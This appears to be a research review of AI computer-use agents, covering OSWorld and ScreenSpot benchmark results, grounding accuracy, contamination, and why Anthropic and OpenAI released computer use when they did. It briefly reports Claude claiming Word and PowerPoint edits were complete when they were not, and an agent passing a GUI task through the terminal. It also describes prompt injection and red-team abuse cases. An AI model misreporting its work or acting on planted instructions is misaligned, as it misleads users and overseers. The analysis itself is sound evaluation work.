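OSWorld's scoring script usually checks only the result, so an agent can sometimes succeed by typing commands in a terminal. One task called for using GIMP to cut two seconds out of a video, but an agent used a command-line video tool instead. An OSWorld score therefore measures more than the ability to use a graphical interface.

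Thirty of the tasks are impossible, often because the feature the user wants doesn't exist. The right response to these is to declare failure, so an agent that gave up immediately on every task would score 8.1%.

For a human baseline, Xie and colleagues recruited computer science students who had not seen the tasks or the software before. They completed 72.36% of the tasks, and the median time per task was just under two minutes.

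### GPT-4o with and without help

From screenshots alone, GPT-4o scored 5.0%, less than an agent that gave up on every task would score. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from before the computer-use release, scored 2.4%. In October 2024, Anthropic reported 14.9% for the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 7.8% for the next-best system that used only screenshots. Claude reached 22.0% when allowed more steps (50 instead of 15, according to Qin and colleagues).

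Claude completed about three times as many tasks as GPT-4o with the same number of steps. Qin and colleagues also list scores for GPT-4o paired with a grounding model, such as UGround, OS-Atlas, Aria-UI or Aguvis. AndroidWorld, the second test in the table, has 116 tasks in 20 apps on a simulated phone, and the task details change from run to run.

| System | OSWorld | AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|
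| GPT-4o alone | 5.0 | – |
| GPT-4o with labelled screenshots | 4.6 | 34.5 |
| GPT-4o with UGround | – | 32.8 |
| GPT-4o with OS-Atlas-7B | 14.6 | – |
| GPT-4o with Aguvis-7B | 14.8 | 37.1 |
| GPT-4o with Aria-UI | 15.2 | 44.8 |
| GPT-4o with Aguvis-72B | 17.0 | – |
| Claude, 15 steps on OSWorld | 14.9 | 27.9 |
| Claude, 50 steps on OSWorld | 22.0 | – |

(The 4.6 comes from Xie and colleagues.)

When GPT-4o didn't have to do its own clicking, it scored about the same as Claude at 15 steps. Claude's lead on whole tasks therefore seems to have come mostly from grounding, and the two models were probably about equally good at planning. The comparison is rough because each team wrote its own prompts, and there is no 50-step score for GPT-4o to compare with Claude's 22.0.

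Models that clicked accurately but planned poorly also completed few tasks. Aguvis-72B scored 89.2% on ScreenSpot, above Claude's 83.0%, but working alone it completed only 10.3% of OSWorld tasks, compared with 17.0% when GPT-4o did the planning. CogAgent-9B, which also beat Claude on ScreenSpot, completed 8.1%.

On AndroidWorld, GPT-4o with labelled screenshots beat Claude by 6.6 points, or about eight tasks out of 116, a gap small enough to be chance. GPT-4o also had an easier job because it did not have to give coordinates. Still, based on the ScreenSpot scores alone, a reader would have expected Claude to win easily.

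The same kind of label did not help GPT-4o on OSWorld. Xie and colleagues suspect this is because desktop screens have too many elements, such as the cells of a spreadsheet, and because some tasks need a precise point that no numbered box marks. Giving GPT-4o a text list of the elements and their coordinates worked better, but it still completed only 11.4% of tasks.

### How errors build up, and how retrying helps

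Suppose a task takes ten clicks, each click succeeds with probability p, and one miss ruins the task. If the clicks are independent, the chance of finishing is p multiplied by itself ten times. With Claude's ScreenSpot accuracy of 83%, that is

0.83¹⁰ ≈ 0.16,

or about 16%. To match the human score of 72% on such tasks, an agent would need to hit about 97% of its targets. GPT-4o's 18.3% gives odds of about one in 24 million.

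This is too pessimistic, because an agent gets a new screenshot and can try again. If it notices every miss, does no harm by missing, and gets one more attempt with the same odds, a step fails only when both attempts fail. Its chance of getting through a step is then 1 − (1 − p)², or about 97% for p = 0.83.

| Accuracy per click | Ten clicks, no retries | Ten clicks, one retry per step |
|---|---|---|
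| 18.3% | 1 in 24 million | 1 in 60,000 |
| 83% | 16% | 75% |
| 95% | 60% | 98% |
| 99% | 90% | 99.9% |

If the agent with 83% accuracy detected only half of its misses, it would finish the task about 35% of the time. So for a model that clicks fairly well, checking the screen after each action can matter as much as clicking more accurately.

Clicks also aren't independent because hard targets tend to appear together. A model that averages 83% might hit 98% of targets in easy programs and 68% in difficult ones. If ten-click tasks were split evenly between the two, the model would finish 82% of the easy tasks and 2% of the difficult ones, or 42% overall, without any retries.

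In practice, second attempts often fail too. Xie and colleagues examined 550 failed runs, most of them probably by GPT-4V, and found inaccurate clicks in more than 75%. The agent would often miss, adjust, and miss again until it ran out of steps. A single misclick can also make all the later steps harder. Sometimes a stray click opened a pop-up or an unrelated program, and the agent couldn't get back. When the researchers moved, shrank or covered windows in 28 tasks that GPT-4V had done fairly well, its success rate fell by 60% to 80%.

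A run can contain a misclick but fail for another reason, as GPT-4o's results with a list of coordinates suggest. More accurate clicking would therefore not necessarily have prevented the 75% of failures that included a misclick.

Results at different step limits give some indication of how much retrying helps. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the OSWorld team's table of verified results for a later edition of the test. The table includes o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, with and without the grounding model Jedi-7B.

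| System | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 9.1 | 17.2 | 23.0 |
| o3 with Jedi-7B | 42.4 | 50.6 | 51.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.1 | 35.8 | 35.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9 | 58.1 | 62.9 |

Going from 15 to 100 steps multiplied o3's score by 2.5 when it did its own clicking, but raised it by only a fifth when Jedi-7B clicked for it. This would be expected if o3 had been using many of its steps on missed clicks. But extra steps didn't make up for the lack of accurate clicking, since o3 alone with 100 steps still did much worse than o3 with Jedi-7B and 15 steps.

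The grounding model added 33 points to o3's score at 15 steps, while GPT-4o had gained 10 to 12 points from grounding models on the original edition of the test. The test editions and grounding models differ, but o3 was also a better planner, and accurate clicking helps more when the plan is good.

### Twenty tasks with Claude

A percentage gives little idea of what a failed task looks like. Hu and colleagues, at the National University of Singapore, watched the October 2024 Claude attempt 20 tasks on ordinary Windows and Mac computers and judged the results by eye. It succeeded at 16:

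| Kind of task | Tasks | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 3 | 2 |
| Work across several programs or steps | 4 | 4 |
| Office software | 9 | 6 |
| Video games | 4 | 4 |

Hu and colleagues sort the four failures into planning errors, action errors and "critic" errors, in which the model misjudges its own results.

Claude made the planning error on the Fox Sports website, where it had to find Formula 1. It correctly opened the longer list of sports but did not scroll down. Instead it went to the account page, which required a login.

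Claude failed one Excel task because of an action error. It had to add up the "ACTUAL" column, in cells D6 to D16. It identified the right column but dragged over C6 to C15, which was the neighbouring column and one row short. Xie and colleagues had seen Claude 3 Opus make a similar mistake, treating column B of a spreadsheet as column C.

Hu and colleagues classify the other two failures as critic errors. In PowerPoint, Claude applied bullet points to a list that should have had numbers. It noticed the mistake and tried to correct it, but failed to select all the text and still ended the task as if the numbering had worked.

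In the last failure, Claude was asked to edit a résumé template in Word, changing the name "Janna Gardner" to "Sonnet" and the phone number to 7355608. Claude planned both changes correctly. But it double-clicked the name, which in Word selects a single word, so it replaced only "Gardner" and left "Janna" on the page. It made the same mistake with the phone number, replacing only part of it. Then it reported that both changes were complete.

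A grounding test would have counted that double-click as a hit, because the pointer was on the name. Claude was wrong about what a double-click would do, and then overlooked the result, which was plainly visible on the screen. All three failures in office software involved selecting text or cells, a skill ScreenSpot does not cover.

Claude recovered from some mistakes. When asked to give a PowerPoint slide a gradient background, it tried to right-click the slide but hit the title box, whose menu had no background option. After a new screenshot showed that the expected panel was missing, Claude found the background command in the Design tab and finished the task.

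The failures in Hu and colleagues' study are more useful than its 80% success rate. That rate is hard to compare with 14.9% because they chose the tasks themselves and sometimes gave the model a lot of help. For one game, the instructions listed nearly every button to press. They also counted an app installation as a success although it had stopped at a request for the user's approval.

*Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected a broader sample by having people set their own tasks. Two anonymous agents attempted each task on identical machines, and the user judged whether each had done it correctly and which was better. The platform had 1,058 users, and 2,201 votes on 12 agents remained after filtering. Users judged the October 2024 Claude correct 35.8% of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 52.3%, and GPT-4.1, an OpenAI general model that came after GPT-4o, 8.6%. The agents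 ranked differently than on OSWorld, and UI-TARS-1.5 did relatively better on tasks resembling OSWorld's. Among agents that completed similar numbers of tasks, users preferred those that corrected their own mistakes.

### From two-minute tasks to two-hour ones

By August 2026, OSWorld-Verified had little room left to measure improvement in the best models. Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% and Claude Opus 5 scored 83.4%, each in a single run of up to 100 steps per task. An agent from the company Intelligence Indeed scored 90.2%, though it could also write code to carry out its actions.

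These scores are above the human score of 72.36%, but that figure comes from the 2024 edition and from people new to the software. Daily LibreOffice users would presumably have done better.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from the XLANG Lab and its collaborators, replaced the short tasks with 108 long ones. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as before. In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim by reading the company's guidelines, matching receipts in an email account with bank transactions, and finding the employee's details in an old report. A new email arrives partway through and changes what the claim should contain. Some of the evidence is inconsistent, and the agent should ask the user about it before submitting. A language model plays the user and answers from a fixed set of facts.

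A simple pass or fail would hide how far an agent got through a job like this, so each task has about 27 checkpoints on average. The binary score is the share of tasks with full marks, and the partial score is the average share of marks. The researchers' own tests gave these results, with a limit of 500 steps:

| Model | Binary score | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6 | 54.8 |
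| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2 | 48.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0 | 49.5 |

Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified but finished about one task in five on the new test. On the tasks it didn't finish, it earned an average of about 43% of the marks. GPT-5.5 made nearly as much progress as the Claude models but finished fewer tasks.

The researchers say these failures are "not about basic GUI control or coding". The agents carried out individual actions well but forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped the final check. They spent less than 7% of their activity on recovering from and repairing mistakes. The résumé task showed the same weakness on a smaller scale.

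Errors also build up over these longer jobs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in the comparison completed a task that takes a person more than 163 minutes.

Clicking also makes up less of the work than it did in 2024. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its activity on code, files and direct access to programs. Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 37% on that kind of work and the same share on the graphical interface. Precision still matters for some tasks, such as rebuilding a part in the design program FreeCAD or pressing a button on a pop-up that keeps moving.

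### Why the newest scores are hard to compare

Later models have done much better on OSWorld 2.0. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 72.6% for that model, 65.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 70.2% for Claude Opus 5. GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task in OpenAI's simulations, compared with about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents may well have improved further with the current generation of models, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4.

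The partial score rose about 18 points, from 54.8% to 72.6%. The earlier 20.6% is a binary score, so it isn't directly comparable with 72.6%.

Even that comparison mixes two sets of tasks. The June results cover all 108 tasks, while OpenAI used the offline set of an August release, which leaves out tasks that need the internet. *RSIAgent* (2026), which used the same release, puts the offline set at 82 tasks. If the missing 26 were harder or easier than average, leaving them out would have changed the score even with the same models.

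The harnesses also differ. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) ran the June release with an extra tool for shell commands, while most official baselines use only the graphical interface. It also used the same Qwen model to do the tasks, play the user and help grade the results, whereas the OSWorld 2.0 team used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to play the user and help with grading. A model grades 11.53% of the marks, so the choice of grader can affect the score a little.

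Developers sometimes change the test. OpenAI notes that its figures for Claude use the official settings, and that Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5.1 used modified tasks and grading. The OSWorld team reproduced the Claude results on the offline set, so comparing 72.6% with 70.2% is fairer than comparing numbers from separate announcements.

The 2.4-point difference equals about two tasks out of 82. In *RSIAgent*'s own runs, one task failed during set-up and counted as zero, which alone could lower a score by up to 1.2 points.

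## What happened when later general models were trained to use computers?

In January 2025, three months after Claude's computer-use beta, OpenAI released its Computer-Using Agent (CUA) in a product called Operator. OpenAI built CUA on a GPT-4o base model, so the two models presumably share most of their general training and differ mainly in what OpenAI did next. Comparing them is therefore close to a before-and-after test of computer-use training. OpenAI first used supervised learning to teach CUA to click. It then used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and training strengthens the ones that work, to teach CUA to reason, correct its errors and handle unexpected events. The training data came from public datasets, web crawls and human trainers who demonstrated tasks on a computer.

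### GPT-4o before and after

OpenAI announced CUA's scores on whole tasks but gave no grounding score. Xie, Deng and colleagues measured CUA's grounding while testing their own grounding model, Jedi, in *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis* (2025). The table compares their CUA results with the GPT-4o scores from Gou and colleagues (ScreenSpot) and Li and colleagues (ScreenSpot-Pro).

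| Targets | GPT-4o | CUA |
|---|---|---|
| Phone, text | 20.2 | 47.3 |
| Phone, icons | 24.9 | 41.5 |
| Desktop, text | 21.1 | 90.2 |
| Desktop, icons | 23.6 | 80.3 |
| Web, text | 12.2 | 92.8 |
| Web, icons | 7.8 | 84.3 |
| ScreenSpot-Pro, all targets | 0.8 | 36.6 |

CUA was tested on the corrected ScreenSpot-v2 and GPT-4o on the original version, but the corrections affected only about 11% of the items and can't explain gaps this large.

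On 23 May 2025, OpenAI (2025) switched Operator to a version of CUA based on o3, but kept the developer version on GPT-4o. Xie and colleagues published their results that same month, so they almost certainly tested the GPT-4o version.

CUA improved most on web pages, where GPT-4o had been weakest, and least on phones. This pattern suggests that the gains came from screen training, since Operator works in a web browser and OpenAI's demonstrations came from people using computers. Better vision in general should have helped on phones too. Phone screenshots are not especially difficult, since the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B hit 97.6% of the phone text targets, while CUA hit less than half. A harness that handled tall images badly could also have held CUA back on phones.

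On ScreenSpot-Pro, CUA correctly located 23.0% of icons, compared with 17.5% for the heavily trained UI-TARS-72B, although UI-TARS was better on text. GPT-4o's knowledge of software may have helped CUA, as it did when GPT-4o described icons for other models to find.

Most of CUA's improvement over GPT-4o probably came from training on screens, though the comparison isn't perfectly clean. CUA learned to reason as well as to click, and it had its own format for clicks, while testers asked GPT-4o for coordinates in an ordinary prompt. But error correction can't help in a test that allows only one click, and better prompts had added only a few points to GPT-4o's score.

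OpenAI acknowledged that CUA still struggled with interfaces it had rarely seen in training. In one demonstration task, formatting text in an unfamiliar web editor, it succeeded in 4 of 10 attempts.

Xie and colleagues also built a test, OSWorld-G, with 564 items on ordinary desktop screens. Some need finer control than ScreenSpot does, such as placing the cursor between two particular characters. CUA scored 40.6% overall. *GTA1* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists a CUA score of 57.8% on a version with instructions reworded to remove the need to know the software. For example, "Open the filter function for search settings" becomes an instruction to click the button with a funnel on it, to the right of the search settings bar. Many of CUA's misses on the original version therefore came from failing to identify which element the instruction meant.

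In 54 of the items, the right answer is to refuse, because the target isn't on the screen. CUA, UGround and UI-TARS never refused. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model from Google, refused in 38.9% of these cases. Jedi refused in 7.4%, even though Xie and colleagues had trained it on more than 2.6 million mismatched pairs of instructions and screenshots. A model that has learned to answer every request with a point will apparently click on something even when the target is missing, which is a problem in an agent whose planner sometimes asks for the wrong thing.

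### How far did general progress go by itself?

OpenAI's general models kept improving at mathematics, coding and answering questions about images, but their clicking improved slowly. Mu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-360°*, tested several of them on 19,780 steps in Word, Excel and PowerPoint:

| Model | Click accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.4% |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% |
| o3 | 30.0% |
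| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 50.5% |
| UGround-7B | 53.9% |
| GUI-Actor-7B | 54.5% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 62.3% |

The last four are small models that researchers trained for grounding or for operating screens. GPT-5 did worse than o3, an older and generally weaker model, mostly because of PowerPoint, where GPT-5 scored 17.4% and o3 scored 31.1%.

Mu and colleagues built the test by having GPT-4o carry out Office tasks, giving the tasks it failed to GPT-4.1, and keeping the runs that succeeded. Both models worked with a numbered list of the buttons and fields on the screen, which Windows supplies through its accessibility interface. For each step, the test uses the thought the agent wrote down as the instruction and the element it acted on as the target. So GPT-4o had trouble pointing at elements that it, or its close successor, had already picked from a list.

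Mu and colleagues also trained two of the models on 79,487 steps from the same collection. Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 35.8% to 82.3%, and UI-TARS-1.5-7B from 62.3% to 82.5%. UI-TARS's lead shrank from 26.5 points to 0.2, so training on the programs in the test had made up for most of the difference in the models' earlier training.

### How much practice does it take?

Gou and colleagues trained UGround on growing amounts of data from a set of 1.3 million screenshots and found that returns diminished after about 100,000. Qin and colleagues trained UI-TARS on about 50 billion tokens, which covered whole tasks as well as clicking.

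Xie and colleagues got a different result with the 4 million examples they made for Jedi. They trained a small model on 10%, 20%, 50% and all of the data, for the same number of steps each time, and accuracy was still rising when they used all of it. The variety of the data may explain the difference. UGround's data comes mostly from web pages, and a model probably learns less from the hundred-thousandth page than from an early one. Jedi's data mixes icons (some of them extracted from program files), working components such as sliders and spreadsheet cells, and layouts of whole applications. Results fluctuated when Xie and colleagues increased only one of these types, and improved more steadily when they increased them together.

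Anthropic's account of training Claude on a few simple programs is more plausible than it sounds next to these numbers. Even a few programs can supply a great many screenshots, and Claude was presumably a much larger model than UGround or Jedi, with less left to learn about what software looks like. UGround's curve fits this explanation fairly well. If a model mainly needs to learn to turn what it sees into coordinates, early examples should help a lot and later ones should mostly add unfamiliar kinds of screen. Claude's 17.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro suggests that it lacked practice on those unfamiliar screens.

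The training method matters as well as the amount. In supervised training, the model usually learns to reproduce the centre of the target, so a click near the edge counts as an error even though it would press the button. Yang and colleagues use reinforcement learning with a simpler rule. The model proposes several points for the same instruction. Each point inside the target's box earns a reward of 1, and each point outside earns 0. The training then compares each reward r with the rest of its group:

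advantage = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Suppose two of eight points hit. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each hit gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each miss about −0.58. Training makes points like the hits more likely and points like the misses less likely.

If all eight points miss, they all get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from that item. This makes reinforcement learning a poor way to begin training a model that almost never hits the target. If every attempt were equally likely to succeed, a group of eight would contain a hit only about 6% of the time at GPT-4o's 0.8% on ScreenSpot-Pro, and about 80% of the time at its 18.3% on ScreenSpot. OpenAI has not published the rewards it used for CUA, but this is a good reason to teach basic clicking from examples first, as OpenAI did.

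Yang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model reached 50.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro. When they also rewarded it for writing out its reasoning before each click, the score fell to 46.9%.

### ScreenSpot-Pro from 2025 to 2026

The table gives results for the general models and CUA on the harder grounding test. The Python column covers runs in which the model could write and run code while working on an item.

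| Model | Alone | With Python | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.8 | – | Li and colleagues |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 17.1 | – | Qin and colleagues |
| CUA | 36.6 | – | Xie and colleagues |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.7 | – | Yang and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.4 | – | Google DeepMind |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.2 | – | Google DeepMind |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.5 | 64.2 | Google DeepMind; OpenAI |
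| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.7 | – | Google DeepMind |
| GPT-5.2 | – | 86.3 | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.8 | – | Fu and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.9 | – | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.3 | – | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.7 | – | OpenAI |

OpenAI published the last three scores in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7%, missing about 115 of the 1,581 targets, while GPT-4o had hit only 13. OpenAI's CUA was ahead of Claude in early 2025, GPT-5.1 was far behind Claude at the end of that year, and GPT-6 Astra was ahead again in September 2026.

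Comparing scores across the two columns puts the models in the wrong order. GPT-5.2's 86.3% is higher than the later GPT-5.6 Sol's 76.9%, but GPT-5.2 had Python. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025) says that scores without the tool are "much lower". GPT-5.1 scored 64.2% with Python in OpenAI's test and 3.5% without it in Google's. OpenAI doesn't describe what its models did with Python, but code can crop and enlarge a screenshot, and zooming raises scores on this test a great deal.

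GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, is the most relevant OpenAI release between these models, but its launch tables don't include a ScreenSpot-Pro score. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* calls it the company's "first general-purpose model with native computer-use capabilities". It completed 75.0% of tasks on OSWorld-Verified, up from 47.3% for GPT-5.2. CUA had been a separate model for using screens, but from GPT-5.4 on, the same model writes code and operates the computer.

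OpenAI's wording suggests that GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 had little or no training in computer use, which would explain their low scores. But GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that preceded GPT-5.4, scored 74.0% on the same test, so the change was probably less abrupt than the word "first" implies.

### Screen training or better vision?

The rise from 0.8% to 92.7% has two obvious explanations. Developers trained their models on screens, and the models also became better at vision and reasoning generally. The companies lean towards the second explanation. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro* presents screen understanding as part of a leap "from simple recognition to true visual and spatial reasoning", and OpenAI says GPT-5.4's computer use builds on improved visual perception.

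Successive releases from one company can't settle the question, because everything changes at once. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, the ScreenSpot-Pro score rose by 61 points, but the score on MMMU-Pro, a test of questions about images from many subjects, also rose by 13. Comparing different companies' models is more useful. Google DeepMind published both scores for four models:

| Model | MMMU-Pro | ScreenSpot-Pro |
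|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0 | 72.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 76.0 | 3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0 | 36.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0 | 11.4 |

GPT-5.1 scored eight points higher than Claude at answering questions about images but was only about a tenth as accurate at clicking. General vision is therefore very unlikely to be enough for accurate clicking. Google was testing a rival's model, so its test harness may have put GPT-5.1 at a disadvantage, but OpenAI's own remark about scores without Python supports the same conclusion.

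Other comparisons come closer to changing one thing at a time:

| Comparison | What changed | Test | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and CUA | Screen training and reasoning | ScreenSpot-Pro | 0.8 to 36.6 |
| CUA on GPT-4o and on o3 | Base model | OSWorld | 38.1 to 42.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B and 72B | Model size | ScreenSpot-Pro | 27.6 to 53.3 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, two image settings | Image resolution | OSWorld-Verified | 64.7 to 74.0 |

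The two versions of CUA are the best evidence for the value of screen training. By itself, o3 is a much better agent than GPT-4o. Yang and colleagues report that o3 completed 20.1% of OSWorld tasks with a limit of 100 steps, while Xie and colleagues report 5.0% for GPT-4o with a limit of 15. After OpenAI trained both models for computer use, their scores differed by less than five percentage points.

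The Qwen results support the other side. Models in this family presumably had similar training data, yet the largest hit almost twice as many targets as the 7B model. Screen training evidently helps a more capable model more. The effect is weaker in UI-TARS, whose 7B version scored 35.7% and whose 72B version scored 38.1%.

Scores also depend on image size, which has little to do with a model's ability. GPT-5.3-Codex gained more than nine points on whole tasks when OpenAI stopped shrinking its screenshots. Image size may also explain part of Gemini 2.5 Pro's poor result on ScreenSpot-Pro, where it scored less than a third as much as CUA. On OSWorld-G, whose screenshots are much smaller, at most 1920 by 1080, it beat CUA by 45.2% to 40.6%.

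The effect of reasoning is harder to judge. Writing out its thoughts made Yang and colleagues' small model slightly worse at single clicks on ScreenSpot-Pro, but in a separate experiment on live phone tasks, it raised the success rate from 39% to 44%. Reasoning seems to help far more when the model can use Python, because it can then take a closer look when it is unsure.

Most likely, screen training raised the general models' scores from a very low level, and larger models and sharper images then determined how much further they rose. A stricter test would train the same general model twice, once with the screen data and once without, and give both versions the same images. Only the developers could do that with a model the size of GPT-6 Astra.

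### Is anything still zero-shot?

Mu and colleagues call all of their first results "zero-shot", even those of UGround and UI-TARS, because none of the models had trained on GUI-360. If the term excluded models with any training in clicking, it would still apply to GPT-4o and perhaps GPT-5.1, but not to CUA, GPT-5.4 or any Claude model since October 2024.

"No tools", the label on OpenAI's September 2026 scores, is a different condition, because it covers only the test and not the training. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra had "targeted training for professional environments", and ScreenSpot-Pro consists largely of professional software. If that training included AutoCAD or Photoshop, the test would no longer measure how well the model copes with unfamiliar software, which was much of its original value. Such training would still be proper, since customers want a model that knows those programs.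 The GUI-360 results give an idea of how much it can help. UI-TARS-1.5-7B had already learned to operate screens, and training on the three programs in the test still raised its score by 20 points.

### Could the models have seen the test?

Contamination, in which test material gets into a model's training data, is a separate worry. ScreenSpot has been public since January 2024 and ScreenSpot-Pro since early 2025, so the training data of any model that used a later web crawl may include them. A screenshot without its answer would probably do little harm. The greater risk is a training set that pairs the screenshots with the correct boxes, perhaps because public collections were merged without a check for overlap.

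Milder forms of this problem are easy to find in published work. Xie and colleagues took the screenshots for OSWorld-G, and some of Jedi's training screenshots, from agents' runs on OSWorld. Even if no image appears in both sets, Jedi was trained on the same simulated desktop it was tested on. GUI-360 has a similar problem because Mu and colleagues built all its tasks on 66 template documents and workbooks, then put 80% of the recorded runs in the training set and 20% in the test set. The 82% scores must therefore partly reflect familiarity with the same files.

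OpenAI addressed this problem for a different test in the GPT-6 Astra announcement. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it. Because the model might have read about older flaws, OpenAI made a second version from flaws of the previous three months. GPT-6 Astra's score dropped to 39.0%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's dropped from 78.5% to 5.5%. The new flaws may be harder to exploit, but drops that large show why testing on new material is useful. OpenAI reported no such check for ScreenSpot-Pro in the announcement, though it would be much easier to do there, using new screenshots of programs released after the model's training ended.

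Some evidence suggests that the models had not memorised the tests wholesale. In Fu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5's score rose from 74.8% to 87.9% when it could zoom in. Zooming in would do little to help a model that had memorised coordinates for the full screenshot, because the target has different coordinates in the crop. Scores also rose over the same period on live tests such as OSWorld, which a model can't pass by remembering where to click in a still image.

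Mislabelled items are another way to check. If the annotator drew the box in the wrong place, a model that was not trained on the answers should usually miss it. If GPT-6 Astra hits many of those boxes, it has probably memorized the answers.

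## Why did Anthropic and OpenAI release computer use when they did?

When Anthropic released computer use in October 2024, Claude could complete about one OSWorld task in seven. Anthropic argued that it was a good time to release the capability, partly because the model was still weak. OpenAI gave similar reasons for releasing its agent, Operator, but launched it three months later, to a limited group of users and under closer supervision.

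### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic assigns each model an AI Safety Level (ASL), which sets the safeguards the model needs and rises with the dangers it could pose. The levels come from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons. In the post on how it developed computer use, Anthropic argues roughly as follows:

1. Computer use mainly makes it easier for a model to apply skills it already has. It adds little to the skills themselves.
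2. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, including computer use, still needs only ASL-2 safeguards.
3. Later models may need ASL-3 or ASL-4 safeguards because they pose catastrophic risks, and computer use might make those risks worse.
4. It is therefore probably better to introduce computer use now, and start on the safety problems "before the stakes are too high", than to add it for the first time to a much more dangerous model.

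The argument also relies on two assumptions that Anthropic did not spell out. The first is that powerful models will eventually get computer use, since otherwise nobody would need the practice. The second is that lessons from a weak agent will still apply to a strong one.

Dario Amodei made much the same case on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He said developers could in theory already have had a model do everything it can do on a screen by connecting it to programs in other ways, but many people can't set up such connections or take a long time to do so. He thought computer use could become "scarier" in a model with ASL-3 or ASL-4 abilities, because it might let the model use those abilities.

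### Did computer use add new dangers?

Anthropic considered three kinds of catastrophic risk in its *Model Card Addendum*. On chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it concluded that computer use would add little risk unless the model also had the relevant knowledge and skills. On hacking, it accepted that computer use might help novices run attack scripts, but thought that people who needed that much help would probably not know enough to be an extreme threat. On autonomy, its tests measured software engineering, which a model can do largely without a mouse. Anthropic called this "preliminary reasoning". It is mostly argument and includes no measurements of what Claude could do through a screen in these areas.

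OpenAI published some measurements three months later. In the *Operator System Card*, it compares CUA, the model behind Operator, with GPT-4o on tasks that a model might need in order to act on its own:

| Task | CUA, using a desktop | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Create a Bitcoin wallet | 10% | 86% |
| Find an access key among the computer's files | 0% | 32% |
| Run a small language model on the computer | 30% | 36% |

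CUA did worse on all three, even though OpenAI had built it on GPT-4o. It tended to read long strings of random characters off the screen instead of copying and pasting them, and got some characters wrong. In another test, it reached the right web page for an Ebola virus genome in all ten attempts but never reported the first 60 letters correctly.

These results support Anthropic's first premise for models of that time. Using a screen was a poor way to do the most dangerous tasks, and a model that could write commands already had a better one. But CUA did worse partly because it read small text poorly, a problem later models could be expected to overcome.

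The premise is less reassuring about ordinary crime. Spam and fraud take little skill and are limited largely by the effort they require, which computer use reduces. Anthropic accepted this and said its main concern was present-day harm. Amodei expected the first misuse to be "petty scams", as he said it is with every new technology.

### Weakness as a safeguard

Anthropic's red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, identified four ways people could abuse computer use: creating accounts in bulk, distributing content in bulk, getting around age checks, and filling in forms abusively. Anthropic judged that none of these was imminent because Claude was too slow and made too many mistakes to do them on a scale that would add to existing risks.

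It was also expensive enough that a spammer would do better with an ordinary script. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Can Control Your Computer* (Jackson, 2024) reports that one user paid about $1.30 to have Claude open and categorise a single web address. At that price, 10,000 fake accounts would cost about $13,000 if every attempt worked and $91,000 if only one in seven did.

A model's weakness is much less of a safeguard against accidents than against large-scale misuse, since an agent that misclicks more often does more things nobody asked for. It also doesn't help much against prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions for the model in a web page or file. A successful attack may need only one easy step, such as opening a link or forwarding an email. Claude's low scores were therefore a good reason to expect little large-scale misuse, but they were weak evidence about the danger to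 a user who left Claude logged in to an email account.

The safeguard was also likely to be temporary, because Claude had learned the skill quickly from a little training. Amodei guessed that within a year models would use computers "very, very reliably". He was aiming for the human level, which he put at 80% to 90%. General abilities were improving too, and Anthropic first applied ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4, seven months after the computer-use beta.

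If the low-stakes period was going to be short, there was reason to start at once but little time to solve problems before the stakes rose. Claude learned quickly, which supports the assumption that powerful models would get computer use anyway. If a strong model needs only a little more training to operate a computer, any company with a strong model can add the skill.

### Precautions at the launch

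Anthropic took some precautions itself and asked developers to take others. Its own included:

- training Claude to recognise and resist prompt injection, using test attacks written for the purpose;
- classifiers, which are programs that detect when someone is using the feature and whether harm is occurring;
- monitoring of requests related to elections, since the US presidential election was two weeks away;
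- "nudging" Claude away from posting on social media, registering web domains and interacting with government websites.

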